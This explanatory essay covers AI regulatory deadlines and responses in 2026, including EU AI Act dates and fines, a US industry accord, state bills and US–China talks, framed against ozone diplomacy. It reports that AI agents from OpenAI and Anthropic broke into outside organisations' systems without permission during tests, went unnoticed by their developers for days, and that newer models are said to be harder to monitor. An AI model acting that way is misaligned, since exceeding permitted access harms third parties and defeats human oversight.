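Nobody needs a test to tell when a date set in law has arrived. Several such dates are coming, and others have only been promised. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that the companies behind its accord had agreed on dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The federal Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, is due to report in 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The European date comes from Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group.

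| Date | What is due | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Accord companies have an internal safety team and an outside auditor | No |
| 31 January 2027 | They have minimum standards for internal controls, and "aim" to have a board committee review compliance | No |
| About 1 February 2027 | The Super Intelligence Force reports on risks and opportunities | No |
| 2 December 2027 | Some users of high-risk AI in the EU must first assess its effect on people's rights | Yes |

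The European Union has shown that a legal date can prompt action. On 2 December 2026 its ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent began to apply, with fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that on the same day the Commission used a separate law to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps. This was an easy case, though, because the product is simple to describe and has few defenders.

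Deadlines for harder duties have slipped. The EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. By contrast, governments brought ozone deadlines for developed countries forward from 2000 to 1996 because engineers kept finding substitutes sooner than expected. Governments can do this when the means of meeting a deadline are improving quickly, but progress on AI safeguards has so far given them little reason to.

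A date also needs a penalty large enough to matter. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, explains. Three percent of a year's turnover is what a company takes in over

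0.03 × 365 ≈ 11 days

A developer that expected to gain more than that by releasing a model early might treat the fine as a cost of business. Losing access to the European market would hurt much more, so the power to restrict models is probably the stronger deterrent. The procedure for fines was still a draft in October. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), officials would have five years to impose a fine, and six kinds of investigative step would each restart the count, up to a limit of ten years. The restarts would keep a slow investigation from running out of time, but a fine imposed in 2036 for a model released in 2026 would come too late to influence the next several generations of models.

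### Whether the 2026 incidents were an ozone hole

The Antarctic ozone hole made governments more willing to act before anybody had proved its cause. AI developers were also surprised in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without permission during a test. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

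Like the ozone hole, these incidents were measured events, whereas most earlier arguments about control had relied on theory and laboratory experiments. They also showed, as the hole had, that the people in charge could miss something large. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A sceptic could still doubt that AI would ever permanently escape human control, but could no longer easily claim that developers would always notice a system exceeding its limits.

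The differences between the breaches and the ozone hole are at least as important as the similarities. The hole came back every spring and grew, and no government could repair it. A developer can contain a breach within days and fix the fault that allowed it, so people may be tempted to treat the whole matter as closed. Because the agents were taking part in security tests, people can also blame the test setup, and for some incidents they would be partly right. The ozone hole was already a regional version of the harm that scientists feared worldwide, while the breaches did limited damage and left people in charge. The breaches also provide no evidence about gradual disempowerment, since a bank that hands its lending decisions to an obedient AI system will never have an incident of this kind.

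Public concern, however, seems much greater than it was over ozone, which ranked only fourteenth in the poll Pielke cites. But the November 2026 exit poll combined AI and data centres, so some of the 56 percent may have cared only about electricity prices.

### What governments did after the incidents

Not every step taken after July 2026 was a response to that month's events. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that President Trump had signed an order in June encouraging developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators access to new models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had proposed 90 days. The EU's new powers took effect on a date its lawmakers had chosen in 2024. Baker Botts connects the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of leading AI companies to the breaches, but Axios reported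 that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident.

The September accord followed the incidents, and it refers to the danger of models hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the document names no auditors, sets no detailed standards for what they must test, and provides no penalties. Y2K auditors could frighten a board because they might refuse to approve its accounts, but an auditor under the accord cannot make a comparable threat, though a bad report could help someone suing the company.

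Crowell & Moring's lawyers see the accord as a step toward lighter regulation, since the June order had at least given the government a voluntary role in examining models before release. If so, the White House responded to the incidents by relying more on the companies that had caused them. Congress may be stricter. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Two months later, the Democrats won both houses. But Trump remains president, so a bill he opposes would need many Republican votes.

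State legislatures have also been waiting impatiently for Congress. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, proposed that large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. His bill failed after the administration objected to it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). He plans to try again, and opposes a federal proposal that would stop states from adding their own rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a conference in December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of the House bill's two sponsors, had already outlined a revision that would let stricter state laws survive.

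The United States and China have moved faster than their rivalry would suggest. In September they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. At the Shenzhen summit in November both sides promised more cooperation, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump told the same gathering that he opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

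This resembles the Vienna Convention, which also left the limits for later. Diplomats needed another thirty months to agree on them, and five months after the report of the ozone hole they had not begun formal negotiations, so the lack of an AI treaty in December 2026 does not show that the incidents had no effect. But the Vienna Convention was a written treaty that many countries signed, and its members had a settled way to add limits, while the dialogue between Washington and Beijing depends heavily on two presidents who get on well.

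The European Commission has asked the most detailed questions. According to a report summarised by Uuk, it wants OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to European leaders that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results independently. Self-reporting missed the illegal CFC-11, which is a good argument for such checks.
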